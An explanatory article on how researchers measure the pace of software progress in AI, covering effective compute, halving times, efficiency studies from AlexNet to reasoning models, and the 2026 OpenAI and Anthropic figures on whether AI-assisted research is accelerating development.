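# Measuring the pace of software progress in AI labs to detect acceleration early

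## What software progress is and why its pace is measured

Software progress is improvement in artificial intelligence that comes from better algorithms, data, fine-tuning, prompts and tools rather than from more computing power. AI has advanced both because companies have bought more and faster chips and because their researchers have learned to get the same results with a fraction of the computation. Since 2020, researchers have tried to measure software progress.

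AI developers now give a growing share of their own research work to AI systems, which has recently created a new reason to measure the pace of software progress. If those systems help find software improvements, software progress should speed up, and measuring its pace regularly is one of the few ways to notice.

### What raises a model's capability

Developers first pretrain a language model by running a very large body of text through a neural network and adjusting the network until it predicts well which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). With more compute, developers can train a larger network on more text. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3, which was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly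 produced incoherent text, while GPT-3 could translate, hold a conversation and write working code.

Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. The best-known example is the move from LSTMs, networks that read a text one token after another, to Transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel during training. Better data has a similar effect. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter and mix their sources and add synthetic training text written by other models. According to a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

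Other gains, usually called post-training enhancements, come after the main training run. Fine-tuning on human feedback turns a predictor of internet text into an assistant that answers questions. Prompting a model to reason step by step can improve its answers without changing the model itself. A scaffold, the program that manages a model's memory, tools and successive steps, lets the model browse the web or work through a long task. In the November 2026 OpenAI post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki treats pretraining as the source of a model's latent abilities and the later techniques as ways to draw them out, though he acknowledges that algorithmic progress can blur the line between the phases.

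A developer can use a software gain to lower costs or increase ability. In Forethought's view, OpenAI mostly lowered costs when it replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly increased ability when it moved on to GPT-4. Savings are much easier to measure than new abilities. For example, it is hard to say how much progress OpenAI made in going from GPT-3.5, a text predictor, to ChatGPT, a usable conversation partner with a good interface. Most measurements of software progress therefore start from efficiency and express everything else in terms of it.

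### Effective compute

The common unit is effective compute. Picture a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and some score of capability on the vertical axis. A developer who keeps one method and adds compute moves up a rising line. A better method reaches every score with less compute, so the whole line shifts to the left. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and Epoch AI gives the definition as a product:

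effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) compared LSTMs and Transformers in small training experiments. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer had an efficiency gain of 6.3, meaning that an LSTM would have needed 6.3 times as much compute to predict text equally well. The Transformer's effective compute, in LSTM terms, was therefore 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain was 26, because the Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, whose benefit grows with training compute. So the picture of two parallel lines is an approximation, and an efficiency figure means little without the scale at which it was measured.

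Effective compute is the product of training compute and software efficiency, so a capability trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose a lab triples its training compute in a year and its researchers double the efficiency of training. Effective compute grows sixfold, just as it would if the lab had used six times as much compute with no gain in efficiency. To distinguish these cases, an observer needs to know the training compute, which companies often don't disclose.

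One way to avoid this problem is to hold the hardware and the target fixed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, a report on work by the Berkeley AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes one example, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard on standardised hardware in the shortest time. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up, in 82 documented steps. Because the hardware is fixed, the whole gain comes from software. But many people had been tuning this one small model for a single purpose, so frontier training may not improve at the same rate.

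### Halving times and yearly factors

Researchers report the speed of such gains in two ways. Some give a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. (Others call the same quantity the doubling time of efficiency.) Others give a yearly factor, the number by which efficiency multiplies in twelve months. If *h* is the halving time in months, then

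yearly factor = 2^(12/*h*)

and in the other direction *h* = 12 / log₂(yearly factor).

| Halving time | Halvings in a year | Yearly factor | Compute still needed after a year, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 2x | 50 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | about 2.8x | about 35 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4x | 25 |
| 4 months | 3 | 8x | 12.5 |

The speedrun's factor of 33 is just over five halvings. If these halvings took about two years, the halving time was a little under five months and the yearly factor was close to 6x.

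Two rates of software progress should be compared by how often compute requirements halve rather than by yearly improvement factors, because the ratio between improvement factors depends on the period measured. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) gives the example of a lab whose compute requirements used to halve every 12 months and now halve every 4, a change that the note treats as the mark of a very dangerous capability if AI causes it. The lab's progress is three times as fast, because over any period its requirements now halve three times as often. Its improvement over one year has risen from 2x to 8x, which looks like a fourfold change, while over two years it would rise from 4x to 64x, which looks like a sixteenfold change.

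Estimates of the current pace vary widely. In its 2025 report on software intelligence explosions, Forethought settled on a halving time of about six months, or 4x a year. The Epoch AI essay's guess is 10x a year, a halving time of 3.6 months, when all training compute is counted, including post-training. Its 80% interval runs from 2x to 50x a year, or halving times from twelve months down to about two. Both sources stress how uncertain these figures are. The spread matters for detecting a speed-up because 8x a year would be a dramatic acceleration for a lab that previously managed 2x, but a slowdown for one that managed 10x. Anyone trying to detect a speed-up therefore has to use the same method to measure the current pace and the pace in the baseline period, the earlier stretch used for comparison.

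### Level, rate and acceleration

Public discussion of AI progress often confuses three quantities: how capable models are, how fast their capability grows, and whether that growth has sped up. A new model that breaks every record is evidence of how capable models are. Records alone cannot show acceleration, because each frontier model would break the last one's records even if progress were steady. Steady exponential growth in efficiency is not acceleration either. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use, such growth is a straight line, and acceleration is an upward bend in that line.

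OpenAI's post of November 2026 gives figures for all three. Pachocki published the log-perplexity of the company's base models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for a model's predictions. The penalty is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next, so lower is better. The levels are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a fit of two straight segments to the series. Log-perplexity fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and about 0.156 a year after it. The acceleration factor is the current rate divided by the rate in the baseline period, which here is 7.1.

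The measured rate depends heavily on which models are included. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are about 0.08 apart, or more than three and a half years of progress at the fitted rate of 0.022 a year, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within about a year of GPT-3.5. The slow average for 2022 to 2025 therefore includes at least one fast stretch, and someone who looked only at those two models in 2023 would have estimated a yearly rate several times higher than the fitted rate now used as the baseline.

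Some of the text is unpredictable in principle, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that near the floor, small drops in loss will come with large gains in ability. A bend in the loss curve, or the lack of one, may therefore not match the change in what the models can do. The loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, and it doesn't capture the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which has made models far more capable without lowering their log-perplexity. The sevenfold figure is good evidence that something changed in OpenAI's pretraining in early 2026, but it doesn't measure software progress as a whole.

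Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration by fitting several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to past data and comparing how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four capability metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Because these metrics measure capability, they don't show how much of the change came from software and how much from compute.

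### Why early notice matters

The concern behind these measurements is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which the hardware stays fixed and progress consists of research papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it arrives after a month and a half, and if that pattern continues, each later doubling comes sooner still. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down when it takes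 more.

Researchers disagree about whether the real loop is on the fast side of that line. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, experiments need compute, and large training runs take months. The Epoch AI essay predicts that automation will speed up progress but that compute will hold it back, and gives about a 15% chance to software progress of five orders of magnitude in a year. Forethought takes the same bottlenecks seriously but finds plausible ways around them. The loop can matter, however, without running away or being fully automated. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticized it partly for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

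Faster progress shortens the time for the work that has to happen between one generation of models and the next. An eightfold gain in efficiency takes three years at a halving time of 12 months, but only one year at 4 months. Testing, security work and legislation do not automatically speed up to match. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* warns that each round of recursive self-improvement (RSI) leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps to build its successor. Forethought's note on company policies adds that a lab may have to repeat its danger tests more often, and that whistleblowers may have too little time to speak up if a company breaks its own rules.

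Outsiders have another reason to want software progress measured. Chips cost billions, take time to make and fill large buildings, so rivals and governments can estimate how many a company has. Forethought argues that this has had a calming effect, because a lab could rule out that a rival with little compute was racing ahead. A better training method doesn't leave this kind of physical evidence. Software progress also makes rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute less effective, because a model below the threshold can eventually do what once took a model far above it.

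Even a company that agrees to outside review may withhold much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the frontier labs. Anthropic had just let METR examine internal data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. McCandlish defended this on the grounds that details of what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

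### Whether progress has sped up, and whether AI is the reason

A lab can move faster because it hired more people, bought more compute for experiments or found one unusually good idea, so evidence of a speed-up doesn't show what caused it. The AI-attributable acceleration is only the part that would not have happened without the use of AI in AI research. If a lab goes from one halving a year to two, and would have reached one and a half without AI, then AI accounts for half of the increase.

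The two companies with published figures for 2026 differ in how much of their acceleration is attributed to AI. OpenAI attributes the sevenfold steepening of its loss curve mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. At Anthropic, METR found that benchmark scores were growing at about 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 and judged that AI was responsible for most of the increase, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI's factor is larger, but the two are not comparable because one is based on loss and the other on points on a capability index. An observer needs a consistent series of measurements and a baseline to establish that the pace has changed. Establishing the cause also requires an estimate of how fast the same lab would have moved without AI, which model scores do not provide.

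## Measuring the compute needed for a fixed result, 2020 to 2024

One way to build a consistent series is to choose a result that a past model achieved and measure how much computation later methods need to match it. Researchers did this for image classifiers in 2020 and 2022 and for language models in 2024. Their central estimates of the time it takes for the required computation to halve ranged from about 8 to 16 months, with wide margins of error.

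### Matching AlexNet

AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 whose success at recognising photographs set off the current wave of interest in deep learning. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used its accuracy as a fixed target. The two OpenAI researchers trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and found the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained a series of later networks, mostly from public re-implementations, and noted when each one reached the same score. The compute for each network is a simple product:

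training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same result. The compute needed had halved about five and a half times in seven years, and Hernandez and Brown give the halving time as 16 months. Over the same period, chips improving at the original Moore's law rate would have gained a factor of 11.

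| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOP per epoch | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

GoogLeNet's gain came from needing far fewer epochs than AlexNet, though each epoch used more compute. ShuffleNet's gain came more from using less compute per epoch.

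Counting operations rather than money excludes hardware improvements from the result. In the public contest DawnBench, entrants cut the cost of training a classifier to a higher accuracy level from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. For the same accuracy, Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold reduction in FLOP. The larger figure also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip's capacity.

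Even a FLOP count depends on small choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. Stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44x to 30x. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of examples changes the network, mattered more. The standard training schedule cut it tenfold in one step at epoch 31, and many networks reached the target accuracy just as that cut came. Hernandez and Brown replaced the step with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy. If the compute needed halves every 16 months, that increase equals 16 to 32 months of progress.

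The pace also varied by task. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier, fell by a factor of 10 in four years, a halving time of 17 months. In machine translation, the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving time of about 6 months. OpenAI's second attempt at training a system to play the video game Dota came two months after the first and used a fifth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing the Dota figure with the others, because it describes one team improving its own system over a short time.

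They also expected their method to understate progress. It measures efficiency gains only after a capability exists, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods, which could have matched it only with vastly more compute, if at all. They suggested that new capabilities might represent efficiency gains of 100x or more. In a section they call more speculative than the rest, they multiplied a 25x efficiency gain between 2012 and 2018 by a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

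### Fitting a curve to many image classifiers

The measured pace of progress can depend heavily on the chosen target. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms appear to save little. For a target near the current record, early methods might need an enormous amount of compute or never get there, so algorithms appear to explain almost all of the progress. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the compute needed on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy (counting only the top guess), every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.7 months for 88%. Hernandez and Brown had found almost the same pace at their two accuracy levels, so the problem may be mild for older targets and severe for those near the current record.

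Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one statistical model to many classifiers, without choosing a single target. They extended an existing dataset of 124 ImageNet models and took each model's accuracy from the paper that introduced it. They avoided re-implementations because an old network can benefit from modern software when rebuilt. Hernandez and Brown had acknowledged that their copy of AlexNet started training from better initial values than the original.

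In the statistical model, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and each of these grows with the calendar as well as with the actual amount used. For compute, the relation is:

log effective compute = constant + *a* × (year − 2012) + *b* × log training compute

The coefficient *a* measures the benefit of a year of algorithmic progress, and *b* measures the benefit of more compute. Progress matches the benefit of doubling compute when *a* × time equals *b* × ln 2, so the compute needed for a fixed result halves every ln 2 × *b*/*a* years. The best estimates of *a* and *b*, 0.159 and 0.154, give a halving time of about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the model to many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. At the ends of that interval, the compute needed falls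 by roughly 10x and 1.4x a year.

They also estimated how much of the improvement between pairs of well-known classifiers came from algorithms, by swapping in the new algorithms, compute and data in every possible order and averaging the results. The share ranged from 25% to 70% across the pairs.

### Two hundred language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, carried the approach over to text. They collected more than 400 models that someone had tested on one of three standard collections: two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They took most of the results from about 200 papers and ran tests on 25 models themselves. Around 231 models, spanning 2012 to 2023, came with the four facts the analysis needed: test loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in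 a network.)

Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data. Hoffmann and colleagues had published this one in 2022 in their work on a model called Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens of training text. *E* is the lower limit on the loss. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, at rates set by α and β.

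Ho and colleagues added time by replacing *N* and *D* with effective quantities that grow exponentially even if nobody builds a larger model:

effective *N* = *N* × e^(*n*·*t*), effective *D* = *D* × e^(*d*·*t*)

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *n* and *d* are the yearly growth rates due to better algorithms. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The fit gave *n* ≈ 0.06 and *d* ≈ 0.90, a total of 0.96. Effective compute grew by a factor of e^0.96, or about 2.6x a year, and the compute needed for a fixed result halved every ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, just under nine months. Bootstrapping gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The study's headline figure, "approximately every 8 months", with an interval of 5 to 14, is rounded from these numbers.

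The total is more reliable than the split between *n* and *d*, which attributes nearly all progress to better use of training text and almost none to better use of parameters. In the bootstrap, fits with a higher rate for one tended to have a lower rate for the other, and neither rate was statistically significant alone. The method also cannot distinguish better text from better use of the same text, so the 8-month estimate includes gains in data quality. Ho and colleagues left out gains made after pretraining.

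The estimate also depended on the choice of equation. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Across the ten best, the median halving time was 7.8 months, close to the main result, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. They also tried the older approach of tracking the compute needed for one level of performance over time. The halving time was 14.9 months for models about as good as Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, and 5.9 months for models about as good as GPT-2.

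The estimated pace implies that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to using 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues urged caution about this figure because nothing in their dataset shows the compute needed falling by even half that factor. Some improvements help only large models, so a tiny model with every modern technique is unlikely to match a huge old one.

### A bug, a wider interval and a possible bias

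The uncertainty grew as the work went on. In the version for the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of 6.1 months with their preferred equation, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3. Across all the equations they tested, the median was 7.5 months and the interval ran from 1.7 to 22.5. The abstract still reports a halving time of about 8 months, with the wider range rounded to 2 to 22 months.

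Parker Whitfill, another researcher, later noticed a bug in the study's code. According to Epoch AI, where several of the study's authors worked, fixing it did not change the numbers much. Epoch AI lists the study's result as 3x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 64x, and attributes the extra width to updated data. The halving time is about 20 months at 1.5x a year and two months at 64x. The interval is too wide for the study to serve as the baseline for detecting a doubling of pace, but the study still supports the broader claim that algorithms improved quickly.

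Whitfill also raised a deeper objection. In the equation, every lab has the same algorithms on a given date, although some labs are plainly ahead of others. These differences would only add noise if labs chose the size of their training runs at random, but a lab can test its methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use. Gains from better algorithms may then be attributed to scale, or the reverse. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on how labs behave. The method understates progress if labs with better algorithms also use more data, and overstates it if they use less because they can stay ahead without it.

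Whitfill illustrated the size of the problem by simulating data with the study's actual dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method gave 16.5% when the correlation between hidden algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that the exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumption about how much labs differ.

The real data contain a hint that Ho and colleagues' study overstates progress. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent for data, β in the scaling law, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is a yearly term divided by this exponent, so if the experimental value is right, the study overstates progress about ninefold, and a halving time of 8 months becomes 6 years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the studies differ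 in many other ways. Ho and colleagues explain the low exponents in their fit differently, noting that about 80% of their models with known compute lie in a range where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes. Public data alone cannot settle the matter, and Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the algorithm or the amount of compute themselves.

### Why public averages miss a recent change

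Both statistical studies assumed a constant rate of progress over the whole period. A single rate fitted to eleven years of models cannot show that the last six months were different. Erdil and Besiroglu considered estimating a separate level of efficiency for each year, but they had too few models. They warn readers not to take their result as evidence that the pace was constant.

Ho and colleagues tested for a single change of pace. They split the period at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and estimated the halving time before and after each split. The halving time was shorter after every split, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and said the test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one. Since the method struggles to detect a lasting change even with several years of data, it cannot detect one that began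 within the past year.

Averaging over a long period also makes a recent acceleration hard to detect. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 16 months for seven years, except in the final three months, when progress is twice as fast. The total rises from 5.25 halvings to about 5.44, and the average halving time falls from 16 months to 15.4. Hernandez and Brown's choice of stopping point for AlexNet changed their result by more than that.

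Looking only at the newest models does not solve the problem either. Five networks set a new efficiency record in the seven years after AlexNet, so the record stays flat for long stretches and then jumps, even if research advances steadily. In language modelling, Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress lowers perplexity (a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with the loss) by around 10% a year, or about 2.6% in three months. Papers differ in how they split text into tokens and in how much preceding text the model sees, and these differences could easily hide a change that small. By Ho and colleagues' rough calculation, the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts alone may have been 10% to 60% as large as the drop from better algorithms.

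Publication also adds a delay, because the studies date a model by when its paper appeared, which is after its developers settled on the methods. Frontier companies now often keep training compute secret, so the most relevant models may never enter the dataset.

### Retraining old recipes inside a lab

Unlike outsiders, a lab has its old code and data, so it can train one model with last year's recipe and another with this year's. The comparison has four steps.

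1. Freeze the old recipe as it stood on the reference date: the architecture, the training settings, the data mixture and the ratio of data to parameters.
2. Train both recipes at several sizes, with each budget a few times larger than the last, and measure every model's loss on the same text, which neither recipe has used for training.
3. Fit a curve to each recipe's results, with loss falling toward a floor as compute grows.
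4. Pick a loss that both curves reach and read off how much compute each recipe needs. The ratio is the efficiency gain, the horizontal gap between the curves.

Ho and colleagues made a calculation of this kind with published curves. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that developers put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that training on more text worked better. Ho and colleagues computed the lowest loss that each rule could reach for a given compute budget and found that the newer rule cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 for PaLM, a much larger Google model. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the study, equates the change with 8 to 16 months of progress. Because the saving depends on scale, as it does with the Transformer, a lab has to report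 the gap at the scale it cares about. If retraining the old recipe at full size would take too much compute, the lab has to extend the curves beyond the data.

The calculation magnifies small differences in loss. Call the part of the loss above the floor the reducible loss, and suppose it falls as compute to the power 0.05. Ho and colleagues' models follow roughly that exponent, and Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.048. If the new recipe has a reducible loss 2% lower than the old one at the same compute, the old recipe needs

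(1/0.98)^(1/0.05) = (1/0.98)^20 ≈ 1.5

times as much compute to catch up. Measurement error grows in the same way. If the lab misjudges the reducible loss by 1%, the answer shifts by a factor of 1.01^20, or about 22%.

| Reduction in reducible loss | Equivalent compute, exponent 0.05 | Equivalent compute, exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22x | 1.07x |
| 2% | 1.5x | 1.14x |
| 5% | 2.8x | 1.4x |
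| 10% | 8.2x | 2.0x |

The last column shows how much the compute estimate depends on the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of about 0.3 for parameters and data separately, which is about 0.15 for compute if both grow in step. With a steeper curve, an error in the loss shifts the estimate less, but only if the lab also knows the floor. If the total loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, an error of 1% in the total is 0.02, nearly 7% of the reducible loss of 0.3. With an exponent of 0.15, that shifts the estimate by about 54%. It is therefore safer to compare the recipes at a loss that both reached, where the floor hardly matters.

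To get the halving time, the lab divides the time between the recipes by the number of times the required compute halved. If the recipes are six months apart and the gain is 1.5x, or 0.58 halvings, the halving time is about 10 months. With a 1% error in the loss, the true gain could be between 1.23x and 1.83x, and the halving time between 7 and 20 months. If the lab cuts the error to 0.2%, the halving time range narrows to about 9 to 11 months.

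Acceleration is harder still to measure, because measuring it requires at least three recipes. For example, a lab might retrain its recipes from January, April and July. If the true halving time is a steady 8 months and the exponent is 0.05, each quarter lowers the reducible loss by about 1.3%. If the lab overstates the April recipe's loss by 1%, the gain from January to April looks too small and the gain from April to July too large, so progress appears to accelerate more than sevenfold when its pace hasn't changed. Understating that loss by 1% would produce a false slowdown.

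Repeating the runs with different random starting values and training at several sizes both reduce random error, but neither corrects a bias in favour of one recipe. Engineers will usually have tuned the new recipe for current hardware and model sizes, while the old one may run with settings that nobody has revisited. Hernandez and Brown's experience with the learning rate shows that such settings can change an efficiency estimate by a factor of two to four. For a fair test, the lab should put the same effort into tuning both recipes and set the procedure before it sees the results.

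With those precautions, retraining can measure the pace over a quarter or two, which public averages cannot. A lab can also combine the old architecture with the new data, or the reverse, to find out which produced the gain. This method requires compute for repeated training runs that produce no new product. Because the comparison uses pretraining loss, it leaves out later gains from fine-tuning, prompts and tools.

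## Counting gains from prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, 2023 to 2026

A lab that tracked only pretraining loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. To include such gains in a measurement of pace, researchers estimate how much more training compute the developer would have needed to get the same benefit without the improvement.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, use different units, so ten more points on a maths test may represent more or less progress than ten more points on a knowledge quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses training compute as a common unit. It calculates an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain in four steps.

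1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute a model would need to reach that higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If an enhanced model does as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5x. The calculation assumes that developers split each compute budget optimally between model size and training text.

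The third step is the hard one, because the larger plain model usually doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results. Where a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, the ratio of their training compute gave them a lower bound. In other cases they assumed that the score rises by a fixed number of points, *g*, for every tenfold increase in compute. An enhancement that adds *d* points then has a gain of

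10^(*d*/*g*)

Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance on some benchmark by as much as a more than 5x increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than 20x increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies frequently find training improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. Comparing the two sets of figures overstates the value of post-training enhancements, because extra training compute tends to help on most tasks, while many enhancements help on only a few.

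The measured gain can also depend on scale. If an enhancement helps large models more than small ones, the extra compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one differs from the compute a developer could save by using the enhancement on a smaller model. A lab that measures pace has to choose one of these definitions and use it consistently.

### A prompt, a tool and a scaffold

Chain-of-thought prompting is the simplest of the surveyed methods. The user puts a few examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, and the model reasons in the same way about the next question. On two sets of math word problems, this raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much training compute (540/62). The method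 needs no training, but the written reasoning can be ten times as long as the answer, so inference (running the model to get an answer) can take up to ten times as much compute.

The 9x figure is probably too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. A better-trained version would have outscored the smaller models by more, so the gain from prompting would have been equivalent to less extra compute. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models on eight datasets, seven gave gains between 1.2x and 2x. Those tasks were also less mathematical, which explains part of the drop. The eighth, a set of algebra problems, gave 0.05x, which is meaningless because the larger plain model scored lower than the smaller one.

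Toolformer is a language model of about 6.7 billion parameters that Schick and colleagues fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, against 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, a gain equivalent to more than 20x the training compute. On question answering, it beat a different model trained with 7 times as much compute. On translation, it showed no significant improvement despite having a translator, so the gain was 1x. Fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of the compute for the original training. Toolformer and GPT-3 also differ in design and training data, so the tools may not account for the whole 20x.

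LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a scaffold that has a model propose several next steps, test them, reflect on failures and pursue the most promising branch. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a basic prompt. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's training compute, but common estimates put GPT-4's at ten times GPT-3.5's, which would make the gain from LATS equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS explored up to eight levels with five candidates at each and called the model twice per candidate, so it used about 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times as much inference compute as a single call.

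| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | About 9x on two maths sets, 1.2x to 2x on most sets with newer models | None | Up to 10x |
| Toolformer | 1x to over 20x, depending on the task | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| LATS | Over 10x on HumanEval | None | About 80x |

Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS improved results on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, by as much as about 400 times more compute would. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 15 points apart on plain prompting, and they took this as the benefit of ten times the compute. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold, and 10^(39/15) is about 400. If the two models had been 20 points apart, the same calculation would have given about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because it rests on only two models.

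The calculation is impossible for many scaffolds, because a language model without one cannot browse the web or run a chemistry experiment, however much compute is used to train it. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another in such cases.

### Reasoning models and the yearly rate

The move to reasoning models was a much larger change than a new prompt. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. In it, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of earlier OpenAI models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would have produced o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute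 by about 9. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x.

These estimates depend on guesses about which models to pair. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, for example, may have been built on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The curve also does not account for improvements in pretraining. If later models had better training methods as well as more compute, the curve overstates the effect of compute, and the true gain from reasoning may be larger than estimated.

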